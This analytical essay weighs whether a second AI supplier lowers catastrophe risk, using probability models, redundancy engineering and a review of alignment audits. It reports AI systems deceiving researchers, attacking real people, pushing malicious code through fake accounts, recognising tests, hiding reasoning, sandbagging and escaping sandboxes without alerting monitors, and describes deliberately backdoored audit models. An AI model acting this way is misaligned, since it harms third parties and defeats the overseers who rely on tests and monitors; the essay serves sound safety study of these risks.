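This seems odd mainly because most backups guard against a different sort of failure. In the NASA paper *Factors which Limit the Value of Additional Redundancy*, Anderson, Stott and colleagues consider a valve that opens on command 95% of the time. Adding a second valve beside it raises the chance that fluid flows on command to 99.75%, but also gives the fluid another way through when it should be stopped. If an unwanted opening would be catastrophic too, the designers must add a valve in line with each of the first two, and the chance that fluid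 flows on command through the four valves drops to 99.05%.

The same difficulty arose in planning fire suppression for the International Space Station. A backup valve made it more likely that carbon dioxide would reach a burning rack of equipment, but a valve that opened by mistake could suffocate the crew. Guarding against both failures would have taken four valves per rack, and NASA chose a portable extinguisher instead. Similarly, a second AI supplier protects against a service stopping, but it adds another system that could do something nobody wants.

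### When a substitute makes withdrawal more likely

The best reason to expect a second supplier to help is that it can raise w. An organisation with only one AI system may know that it is misaligned and still keep using it, because the work cannot stop. According to *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, a 2026 paper on keeping military systems under state control, a system that shuts down when its model becomes unavailable may be safer than one that carries on regardless, but it is "strategically brittle" without a replacement. The paper recommends building systems so that one model can replace another, for example by converting every model's output to a common format and keeping the rules on escalation and authorisation outside any supplier's software.

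A contract with a second supplier therefore does not guarantee a substitute. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) explains that features tied to one provider's models, along with bundled analytics and developer tools, can deter even well-resourced organisations from switching.

Suppose p is still 10%, d is 0.9, and w is 0.3 for a sole supplier that nobody can do without and 0.95 where a working substitute exists. These values are illustrative, not measured. The risk from the sole supplier is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.3), or 7.3%. With two suppliers, the risk from each is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or 1.45%, and the total is 2.9%.

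| Chance of identification, d | One supplier, w = 0.3 | Two suppliers, w = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.3% | 2.9% |
| 0.61 | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| 0.2 | 9.4% | 15.5% |
| 0 | 10% | 19% |

Adding a second supplier cuts the risk by more than half at d = 0.9 but raises it by about two thirds at d = 0.2. The risk is the same with one supplier or two at a d of about 0.61. At d = 0.2, withdrawal is still three times as likely with two suppliers as with one, but this helps little because the customer seldom finds out which system is bad.

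A short formula gives nearly the same break-even. Write w₁ for the chance of withdrawal with one supplier and w₂ for the chance with two. For small p, the risks are equal when 1 − dw₁ = 2(1 − dw₂), so

d = 1/(2w₂ − w₁)

With 0.3 and 0.95 this comes to 0.625. The exact calculation gives slightly less, because two misaligned systems can cause only one catastrophe between them. The exact break-even moves as follows when one input changes at a time:

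| Change to the example | Break-even d |
|---|---|
| None | 0.61 |
| p = 1% | 0.62 |
| p = 30% | 0.59 |
| w₁ = 0 | 0.51 |
| w₁ = 0.6 | 0.76 |
| w₁ = 0.8 | 0.91 |
| w₂ = 0.8 | 0.76 |
| w₂ = 0.7 | 0.90 |
| w₂ = 0.6 | None: one supplier is always safer |

The break-even hardly depends on p, the input people know least about, so someone who puts the chance of misalignment at 1% and someone who puts it at 30% can still agree on whether to take a second supplier. It depends much more on w₁ and w₂. If customers could usually drop their only supplier anyway, having a substitute helps them little, and the second system's own risk outweighs the gain. With w₁ at 0.3, w₂ would have to reach about 0.64 before two suppliers were safer than one, even if customers always identified a misaligned system.

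Suppliers beyond the second are harder to justify, because the second already provides a substitute. With d at 0.9 and w at 0.95, the risk is 2.9% with two suppliers, 4.3% with three and 7.0% with five, which is almost as high as with a sole supplier. Even if a third supplier made withdrawal certain, the risk with three would be 3.0%, still slightly higher than with two.

Reliability engineers find similar limits. Levitin, Ng and colleagues (2013), in *Reliability of systems subjected to imperfect fault coverage*, state that extra parts cannot raise reliability indefinitely when coverage is imperfect. *Achievable Limits on the Reliability of k-out-of-n:G Systems* (2008) finds that, over a wide range of realistic coverage values, the best number of parts is two where each part has its own chance of recovery and four where the parts vote. Adding more parts than that makes failure more likely.

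Those engineers also count it as a failure when every part has stopped working, and customers care about this too. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of being misaligned, each misaligned system has an 85.5% chance of being stopped, and both a catastrophe and the loss of every system count as failures. The chance of failure is then 10% with one supplier, 3.6% with two and 4.3% with three. A second supplier reduces this chance even if w stays the same, because the service is more likely to keep running. A customer who judges a second contract by overall reliability may therefore approve it without noticing that it raises the risk of catastrophe.

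### When a second supplier changes the chance of identification

The example holds d fixed, but a second supplier could change it in either direction. A team that tests two systems on the budget it had for one may test each less thoroughly. In the example, d could fall from 0.9 to about 0.66 before two suppliers lost their advantage over one.

The security of nuclear sites raises a similar problem. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warns that adding guards can increase the risks it is meant to reduce, partly because every extra guard might be working with the attackers. Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) adds that hasty hiring can weaken background checks, which makes a traitor more likely to get in. The AI equivalent is a higher p for the suppliers added last.

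Bunn also gives the case for a larger force. It can follow a two-person rule, so that nobody is ever alone with the means to cause a catastrophe. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the site is in serious trouble, but one traitor among twenty makes little difference. Some of this carries over to AI, since one supplier's system could check another's. That could raise d, or mean that a harm one misaligned system could have caused now takes two. Merely having two systems at work in different places doesn't provide this protection.

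### Keeping the second supplier out of use

A spare supplier gives customers a substitute that they don't rely on every day. Johnson describes software that works this way, running a primary version until it fails an acceptance test and only then switching to the next version. A misaligned spare can do little harm while it has no real work or access.

With d at 0.9 and w at 0.95, the supplier in use carries a risk of 1.45%. In 8.55% of cases the customer finds that it is misaligned and moves to the spare, which then carries its own 1.45%. The total is

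0.0145 + 0.0855 × 0.0145 = 1.6%

This is a little over half the 2.9% risk with two suppliers in use. When identification is poor (d = 0.2), the risk with a spare is 8.3%, compared with 9.4% for a sole supplier and 15.5% for two in use. If identification never succeeds, the spare never enters use, and the risk stays at 10%.

These figures assume that an idle spare is as good a substitute as a supplier already doing half the work. It may be worse, since staff have less practice with it and nobody has tried it under a full load. But a spare that gives a w of only 0.81 still leaves the same 2.9% as two active suppliers with a w of 0.95.

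*Software Tool Combining Fault Masking with User-Defined Recovery Strategies* (2014) reports that in hardware, too, adding one spare to three voting units can improve reliability considerably, even if the system sometimes fails to identify the bad unit and replace it with the spare.

The 1.6% and 2.9% figures don't include the drop in w when the first supplier has gone and the second becomes a sole supplier. Its w should then fall back to 0.3 unless the customer has found a third. Counting this raises the risk with a spare from 1.6% to 2.1%. With two suppliers in use, the correction applies when both are misaligned, and it raises the risk from 2.9% to 3.4%. The break-even moves only slightly, from 0.61 to 0.63.

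The correction is larger if a shared flaw makes both systems misaligned together. With the 5% shared flaw from the earlier example, the risk with two suppliers in use is 5.4%, and the break-even rises to about 0.68. A substitute therefore needs to differ from the system it replaces in whatever might have made that system misaligned, and choosing a different company doesn't guarantee this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), switching to a different model made failures less correlated in all six comparisons, but whether the new model came from the same company made no consistent difference. That test used only one replacement model of each kind, so it is weak evidence about suppliers in general.

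### Discoveries that come too late

Both d and w count only what happens before the harm. Suppose auditors eventually find 95% of misaligned systems, but make half of those discoveries after the harm. Then d is 0.475, well below the break-even in the example, and reporting only the 95% would be badly misleading.

The effect of time can be worked out from rates. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats catastrophe as a hazard, meaning the chance per month that it happens now, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year, so a system gets more chances to do harm the longer it stays in use. Let a misaligned system cause the catastrophe at a rate of h per month, and let testers find it at a rate of m per month. The chance that the testers get there first is

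d = m/(m + h)

This has the same form as Clymer and colleagues' formula for the chance that a system succeeds before it is caught. They suggest estimating the two rates in mock environments. Testers would let a system pursue its best strategy for causing harm and record how often it succeeds and how often they catch it.

If withdrawal then takes L months, the system must also do no harm in that time, which has probability

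w = e^(−hL)

Suppose h is 20% a month, so that an unstopped misaligned system does its damage after five months on average. Then w is 0.30 if withdrawal takes six months and 0.95 if it takes eight days, which are the two values in the example. Six months is the notice that OpenAI gives before it retires a generally available model, according to *When the Model Retires* (2026). To make two suppliers as safe as one, testers would also have to find a misaligned system within about three months on average.

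A substitute is worth less if the danger builds more slowly. Let h be 2% a month and m 18%, which again makes d 0.9. A customer who takes six months to drop a sole supplier has a w of 0.89 and a risk of 2.0%. With two suppliers and an eight-day switch, the risk is 2.1%. Leaving faster helps little because the customer usually has time to leave the sole supplier, and the second system's risk cancels out that gain.

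Assuming constant rates probably understates the customer's risk. In Gan's model of a race between developers, three quarters of the hazard in an 18-month race falls in the last three months, when the systems are most capable. A customer who needs six months to leave a supplier would then have to start before most of the danger had arrived. A system may also act sooner once its users become suspicious, which would raise h during the withdrawal. If a misaligned system behaves perfectly until it strikes, m is zero however long its behaviour is monitored, and only a search for hidden goals could identify it.

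### False alarms

Tests can also flag sound systems. Suppose 10% of systems are misaligned and a test wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. Among 1,000 systems, 100 are misaligned and 900 are sound. At d = 0.9, the test flags 90 misaligned systems and 45 sound ones, so 67% of the flagged systems are misaligned. At d = 0.2, it flags only 20 misaligned systems but still 45 sound ones, so 31% of the flagged systems are misaligned.

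A customer who learns that most alarms are false will hesitate to act on the next one, so a low d can also lower w. The hesitation is greatest with a sole supplier, because it takes unusual resolve to shut down a system that nobody can do without when such alarms are wrong two times out of three. If a substitute is ready, acting on such an alarm causes only a few days' inconvenience.

A substitute can also help by making a stricter test practical. Most tests can be made stricter, so that they catch more misaligned systems but also flag more sound ones. Suppose a test has a d of 0.6 with 5% false alarms, and a stricter version has a d of 0.8 with 20%. With the first test, the risk is slightly higher with two suppliers (8.4%) than with one (8.2%). A customer with a substitute can tolerate the stricter test's extra false alarms, and using it lowers the risk with two suppliers to 4.7%. The stricter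 test would cause frequent disruption, though, because only 31% of the systems it flags are misaligned. Even if both suppliers are sound, it will flag both about 4% of the time, leaving the customer without a supplier.

The proportion of alarms that are true depends heavily on p, although the break-even barely does. If only 1% of systems are misaligned, even a test with a d of 0.9 and a 5% false alarm rate is right about only 15% of the systems it flags. So people who disagree about p may agree that a second supplier is worth having but disagree about whether to act on an alarm.

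Passing the test is also only weak evidence of alignment when d is low. If p is 10% and the test falsely flags 5% of aligned systems, a system that passes still has a 1.2% chance of being misaligned when d is 0.9. When d is 0.2, the chance is 8.6%, only slightly below the 10% before the test.

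## Testing whether a misaligned system can be identified before it is used

In the worked example, a second supplier lowered the risk only if customers had at least about a 61% chance of identifying a misaligned system in time. Nobody has measured that chance for real misaligned systems, so the evidence has to come from audits of current models and experiments in which researchers deliberately build misaligned models.

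An alignment audit is a planned search for hidden goals or harmful tendencies in a model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, treats audits as one of three parts of oversight in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* The other two are monitoring models during use and investigating incidents afterwards. The best time for an audit is before release, when no customer depends on the model yet and it is easy to drop. If the audit misses a problem, someone has to catch it while the system is doing real work.

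### What auditors do

Most audits begin with behavioural tests. The auditors put the model in a situation where it could misbehave, such as a programming task that is easier to fake than to solve, and record what it does. Anthropic automates much of this work. One AI system, the investigator, sets up the scenario and plays the user, and another, the judge, grades the transcript. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of how the company tested its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes sessions with a working Linux desktop and real coding tools. Some included copies of Anthropic's own code, and some started from real sessions that had previously led to worrying behaviour. An older model and Mythos Preview itself both served as investigator and judge, and Anthropic found no sign that Mythos Preview favoured itself.

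These tests show what a model does in the situations auditors thought of, but they show much less about why. A model may cheat on a programming task to get a high score, because it misread the instructions, or in pursuit of some other goal. When Mythos Preview misbehaved in testing, Anthropic concluded that it was trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quotes the company as "fairly confident" that no unrelated hidden goal was involved. The inference is reasonable, but the tests would not have detected a hidden goal that they gave the model no occasion to pursue.

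Auditors also interview the model, asking what it wants and what it would do in a given case. Interviews take little effort, and an honest answer could reveal something that no test would. But developers train models in how to talk about themselves. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people through the software they maintained, though they had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the situation in simulation. The model often attacked even in versions where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. An auditor would have learned little from that answer about what the model was going to do.

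An auditor can write the first words of the model's reply and let it continue, which is called prefilling. An auditor can also have the model write the user's next message, or continue plain text with no conversation around it. Models sometimes reveal things in these formats that they were trained to withhold as an assistant.

Auditors who can see the training data can search it for material that might have taught the model an unwanted goal, such as documents that describe misaligned behaviour or exercises that rewarded cheating. The search may explain a suspicion or suggest a fault that nobody had thought to test for. But finding such material does not show that the model learned the goal. There is also too much data to read in full, so auditors need some idea of what to look for.

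The last method is to study the model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers (activations) that it computes at each step. A sparse autoencoder separates these into features that tend to match recognisable concepts. An activation oracle is a second model trained to describe the activations in words. Steering means adding a chosen pattern to the activations and watching how the behaviour changes. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic used methods of this kind and found that the model's activity represented some of its reckless actions as transgressive while it was taking them. *Section 4a*, a summary of the alignment tests on Mythos Preview, describes internal patterns of concealment and rule-breaking during bad actions, even when the model's written reasoning showed no sign of either.

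Auditors come closest to observing a model's goal when they examine its internal activity. A pattern for concealment shows that the model is representing concealment, but not what the concealment is for. A goal that plays no part in the test may not appear in that activity at all.

An ordinary customer can run behavioural tests and interviews, but only the developer and perhaps a few outside testers can examine the training data and internal activity of most commercial models. For most customers, d therefore depends largely on the developer's own testing, which they have to take on trust.

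### Experiments with planted goals

To measure how often audits succeed, researchers need models they know to be misaligned, so they train some to be. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the scoring system that developers use to train models, and to hide that it was doing so. They gave it to four teams who did not know the objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, using a mixture of internal analysis, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth could only send the model queries, much as a customer would, and failed.

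Three successes in four attempts give an estimate of 0.75 for d, but with so few attempts the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.19 to 0.99. All four teams also examined the same model, so their results are little guide to how they would have done with a different hidden goal.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so that the exercise could be repeated thousands of times. The researchers started from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model and gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some were almost comic, such as defending the dignity of inanimate objects. Others were closer to what a government might worry about, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or planting weaknesses in the scoring code it writes for training other systems.

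The researchers trained four models to show each behaviour, 56 in all. Two of the four learned it from 40,000 invented documents describing it, and the other two from 3,000 conversations demonstrating it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. At first the models often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them to stop, using a milder method for half and a stricter one, which explicitly penalised confessions, for the rest.

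The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by 2026 standards. It questioned each target until it had written 25,000 tokens (pieces of words), then listed ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right. The investigator did 16 runs on each target with each of 13 sets of tools.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
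| Chat, plus transcripts from an existing automated audit tool | 30.9% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus automated sampling of the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus automated continuation of plain text | 58.0% |

In the three best set-ups, a helper model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results at once. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, these set-ups did no better than chat. Studying internal activity helped with some models but, on average, never matched the best prompting tools.

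How a model had acquired its behaviour affected the investigator's success even more than the choice of tool. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time with models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, compared with 22.2% for models that had learned from conversations and had the stricter training. The best tool succeeded 58.0% of the time overall, mostly because it reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of document-trained models. That leaves an average of about 31% for the models trained on conversations.

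The investigator also failed for reasons other than missing evidence. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation without a helper, it never used the tool. One model grew steadily more enthusiastic as conversations went on, and the investigator read a direct description of this behavior but interpreted the behavior as flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a guess is much easier than thinking of the right one. Most of an auditor's work on an unknown model is the harder task of thinking of the right guess.

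Some features of the benchmark make d look higher than it would be in practice. The investigator had ten guesses, and every model had something to find. Because the benchmark contains no sound models, it gives no false alarm rate, and an auditor who lists ten suspicions about every model would wrongly flag all the sound ones. Other features make d look lower, since a large developer would use a stronger investigator, give it more time and add human experts.

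A developer could also repeat the audit. Ten independent attempts with a 22.2% chance of success each would find the behaviour 92% of the time, but the attempts aren't independent because some behaviours are harder to find than others. Using chat alone, the investigator found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and a habit of deferring to users in only 17. Changing tools can help more than repeating the same audit. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, success rose from 1 run in 16 with chat to 15 in 16 with automated prefilling. But an auditor who doesn't know which behaviour is hidden can't know which tool will reveal it.

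*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (AISI, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. This matters here because a model that hides its abilities may be mistaken for one that could not cause a catastrophe alone. One team prepared ten models and another had to work out which were sandbagging. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, auditors who could only send prompts did not have enough access to do this. Several techniques based on the models' internal activity looked promising, but only after the game had ended and the testers knew which models were which. AISI declined to give a detection rate based on one team and ten models.

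### Whether planted goals resemble real ones

A planted goal is probably easier to find than one that arises during ordinary training. Researchers add it through a short period of extra training at the end, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes only a small and readable part of the model's internal representations. A goal that formed gradually over the whole of training might be spread through the model and leave no clear trace. Auditors of real systems also don't know whether there is a hidden goal to find.

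However, the models in these experiments were specially trained not to confess, and a naturally misaligned model might not have learned to hide anything. If it cheats, lies or exceeds its instructions whenever that seems useful, simple tests should often catch it.

Most of the planted behaviours are also habits, but the worry is about goals. A habit looks roughly the same each time, while a system with a goal may act quite differently in different situations and may do nothing unusual for a long time. The model built by Marks and colleagues comes closer to having a goal, because it also did things it had never practised if it had learned that the scoring system would reward them. None of these models was capable enough to plan over months how to avoid being caught by its auditors.

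Changing the training method more than halved the success rate in AuditBench, so there is little reason to expect the same figures for a goal that no one planted. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that the results may not carry over to future models, and they recommend testing audit tools on many different kinds of target.

### What a clean record can rule out

If an audit finds nothing, the developer has a clean record, and statistics set a limit on what that proves. Suppose a model fails with probability q on each run and the runs are independent. The chance of n clean runs is

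(1 − q)^n

If a system fails independently on each run with probability q, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − q)^n. Testers normally rule out any failure rate that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − q)^n equal to 0.05 gives q ≈ 3/n when q is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after 10,000 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%, which still allows up to 300 failures in a million uses.

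A rate of 300 mistakes in a million would be excellent for refund requests, but it is too high where a single failure could do serious harm. To show, with the same confidence, that a model has less than a 1% chance of failing at least once in a million uses, testers would need about 300 million runs without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the test runs are a fair sample of real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. If the second assumption is false, more runs don't help, because a system that waits for a real opportunity and can tell it from a staged one will pass 300 million tests as easily as 10,000.

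### When a model recognises the test

There is now a good deal of evidence that models notice when someone is testing them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in AISI's tests, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the earlier Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. The tests differed, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

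A model can suspect that a scenario is a test without behaving differently because of it. To come closer to measuring the effect on behavior, Anthropic has an investigator with access to the model's internal activity examine each audit transcript. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post's criticism is that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

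A simple model shows how much could depend on the answer. Suppose a system behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, never mistakes real use for a test, and does something revealing in one of every 1,000 runs where it does not recognise the test. Only the tests it fails to recognise then count as evidence. The table shows what 10,000 clean runs would not rule out, and how likely 10,000 runs are to expose the system.

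| Share of test runs recognised | Runs that count | Failures per million uses not excluded | Chance of exposing the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 300 | over 99.9% |
| 43% | 5,700 | about 530 | 99.7% |
| 90% | 1,000 | about 3,000 | 63% |
| 96% | 400 | about 7,500 | 33% |
| 99% | 100 | about 30,000 | 10% |

A system's ability to recognise tests has little effect until it recognises nearly all of them, and then the effect is large. In this example, d falls below the break-even of 0.61 when the system recognises about 91% of its tests. The one-in-1,000 rate is invented, and a more careless system would be caught sooner. Still, reducing recognition from 99% to 90% would help testers more than running five times as many tests.

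A model can also behave worse when it thinks it is being tested. In simulations run by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. They found similar but weaker results in models from other developers. A model that mistakes real people for simulated ones is dangerous even if it has no wish to deceive. They therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model has written that nothing in it is real.

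Anthropic and AISI found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about the reason for the improvement, which may be better training or greater awareness of being tested. Test scores alone fit either explanation. Testers could distinguish between them by suppressing the models' recognition of the test and checking whether the improvement remains.

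### When written reasoning leaves things out

Auditors rely heavily on the reasoning that models write before they act, because a plan to cheat is much easier to spot there than in the finished work. A small training run at Google, which was not part of any production model, illustrates how this evidence can deteriorate. A penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

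During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

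If the 26% increase is a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, the ones it didn't mention became about four times as common. A developer who tracked only the wording would have thought the problem was shrinking. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite this run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning. The policy is sensible, but customers can't easily check that a supplier follows it or hasn't broken it by accident.

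Models may also need less written reasoning than they used to. According to 凤凰网, without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the previous best. AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving out particular content when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once told they were being monitored.

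AISI then tried a monitor that could see only the model's actions. In the weakest of its simulated sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what a model can reach), 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for models tested earlier. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

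### A model that failed its tests

Audits can catch misaligned systems before release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short on safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in internal tests the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected a major improvement in work without human help, so the decision had a commercial cost.

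This is much like the Air Force grounding a poor prototype. OpenAI could drop GPT-6.1 Astra without interrupting anyone's work because no customer depended on it yet and GPT-6 Astra was already on sale. The case is also good evidence that d is not close to zero, since at least one large developer found serious misbehaviour in time and acted on it.

The GPT-6.1 Astra case can't be used to estimate d, the chance that a misaligned system is identified before it is used, because nobody knows how many misaligned models got through. If Astra was the only misaligned model among the leading developers' recent ones, they caught all of them, but if three others passed their tests, they caught a quarter. The public hears about the models that developers shelve, and about the others only if something goes wrong. The misbehaviour that the tests found was also fairly open, which is the easiest kind to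 find.

Claude Mythos 5 is a harder case. In its pre-release audit, Anthropic rated the model roughly comparable to its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and more aligned than other developers' models, but also recorded that it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals. A few weeks or months later, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Whether the audit identified the problem depends partly on definition, because Anthropic found the tendency but judged it small enough to release the model. For d, a finding counts only if the people who receive it conclude that the system is misaligned.

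### Which value of d to use

Only the planted-goal experiments give actual percentages. The AuditBench figures can be used directly in the earlier example, where p is 10% and a second supplier raises the chance of timely withdrawal from 0.3 to 0.95.

| Source of d | d | Risk with one supplier | Risk with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest models, average over tools | 0.22 | 9.3% | 15.2% |
| All models, chat only | 0.36 | 8.9% | 12.8% |
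| All models, best tool | 0.58 | 8.3% | 8.8% |
| Easiest models, best tool | 0.87 | 7.4% | 3.5% |

The second supplier clearly reduces the risk only in the last row. For a system that tries to hide its goals, the evidence seems to support a d between 0.2 and 0.6, though d could well be lower if the system recognises nearly every test. For a system that misbehaves openly, d may be 0.9 or higher. On this evidence, customers have some reason to add a second supplier if they expect mostly open misbehaviour, and a reason not to if they mainly fear concealment. Besides audits before release, monitoring in use can add to d, and one supplier's models can be used to test another's.

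If developers could verify a system's goals, choosing a supplier would be much easier, because a customer could use a system whose goals were known to be right. No developer can do this yet. A goal affects what a system does in every situation, including ones that have not arisen, but tests cover only a limited number of them. Two systems can have identical test records and still act differently when one of them gets the chance to achieve its goal. Reading the goal from the system's internal activity would avoid this problem, but current methods identify some of the concepts in that activity and cannot guarantee that they have found them all.

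Developers word their own conclusions cautiously. In a report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it did "not believe" the model had dangerous coherent goals. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere, and unknown to the company, is "very unlikely". The evidence comes from experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the actual training and the alignment tests. Each alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they are stronger, provided they don't share a weakness. But experience with earlier models is reassuring only if someone would have noticed a misaligned one, which depends on the same audits. Anthropic acknowledges that models may notice tests more often than it believes, and that misalignment confined to particular contexts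 may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

The next month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company had become less certain after disclosures that Claude models had got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, though it had not found a hidden goal.

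## Using one supplier's systems to find faults in another's

In most of the audits described so far, a developer tested its own model. A customer with two suppliers can also give both systems the same task and compare what they do. This is the best reply to the claim that variety helps only people who can already identify the bad system, because comparing the systems is a way to identify it.

Comparison need not be very good to justify a second supplier. Suppose audits alone identify 36% of misaligned systems, the AuditBench figure for chat only. In the earlier example, two suppliers were riskier than one at that rate. The risks become equal if comparison raises the share identified to about 57%, which requires it to catch about a third of the misaligned systems that audits miss. If half of all misalignment comes from a shared flaw that comparison cannot reveal, it must catch about two fifths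 of the rest.

The second system can review the first system's output while otherwise staying in reserve, like the spare supplier described earlier. In that case, the same improvement in d lowers the risk from 8.9%, the figure for a sole supplier, to about 5%.

### What agreement and disagreement show

If a question has one right answer and two systems answer it differently, at least one of them is wrong. Customers can spot the disagreement without knowing the right answer, so they can check far more output than people could read. They can also compare systems on real work, where being able to recognise tests doesn't help a misaligned system.

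Agreement between two suppliers' systems is much weaker evidence than disagreement, because both systems may have made the same mistake. A misaligned system that behaves perfectly until it has an opportunity to misbehave will also agree with a sound one until then.

Engineers have compared programs in this way for decades. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of a program from one specification, a computer runs them together, and the system uses the majority's output. Some advocates also proposed testing new software by treating any output as correct if two versions agreed on it. Both uses rely on separately written programs seldom failing together.

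### Programs that failed together

Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of that assumption in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and checked the results against a reference program.

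Six versions never failed, and all but four were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more versions failed on 1,255 of the inputs, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent, and on two inputs eight versions failed at once. Having versions written at different universities did not prevent shared faults, since all those that Knight and Leveson analysed involved versions from both.

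Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. The program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the second case. Four compared the cosines of the angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and the two researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had tested one small program and concluded only that several versions may be less reliable together than they would be if they failed independently. More testing can't easily settle the matter for life-critical software, where it is most important. According to Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical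 Software Reliability*, experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates such software requires.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to five agent systems, running 23 models in total, and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. On 429 of a million inputs, at least two of these programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

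Using a different agent system only modestly reduced shared failures. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

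Ron and colleagues tried majority voting in all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and it still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is useful even though the failures are correlated.

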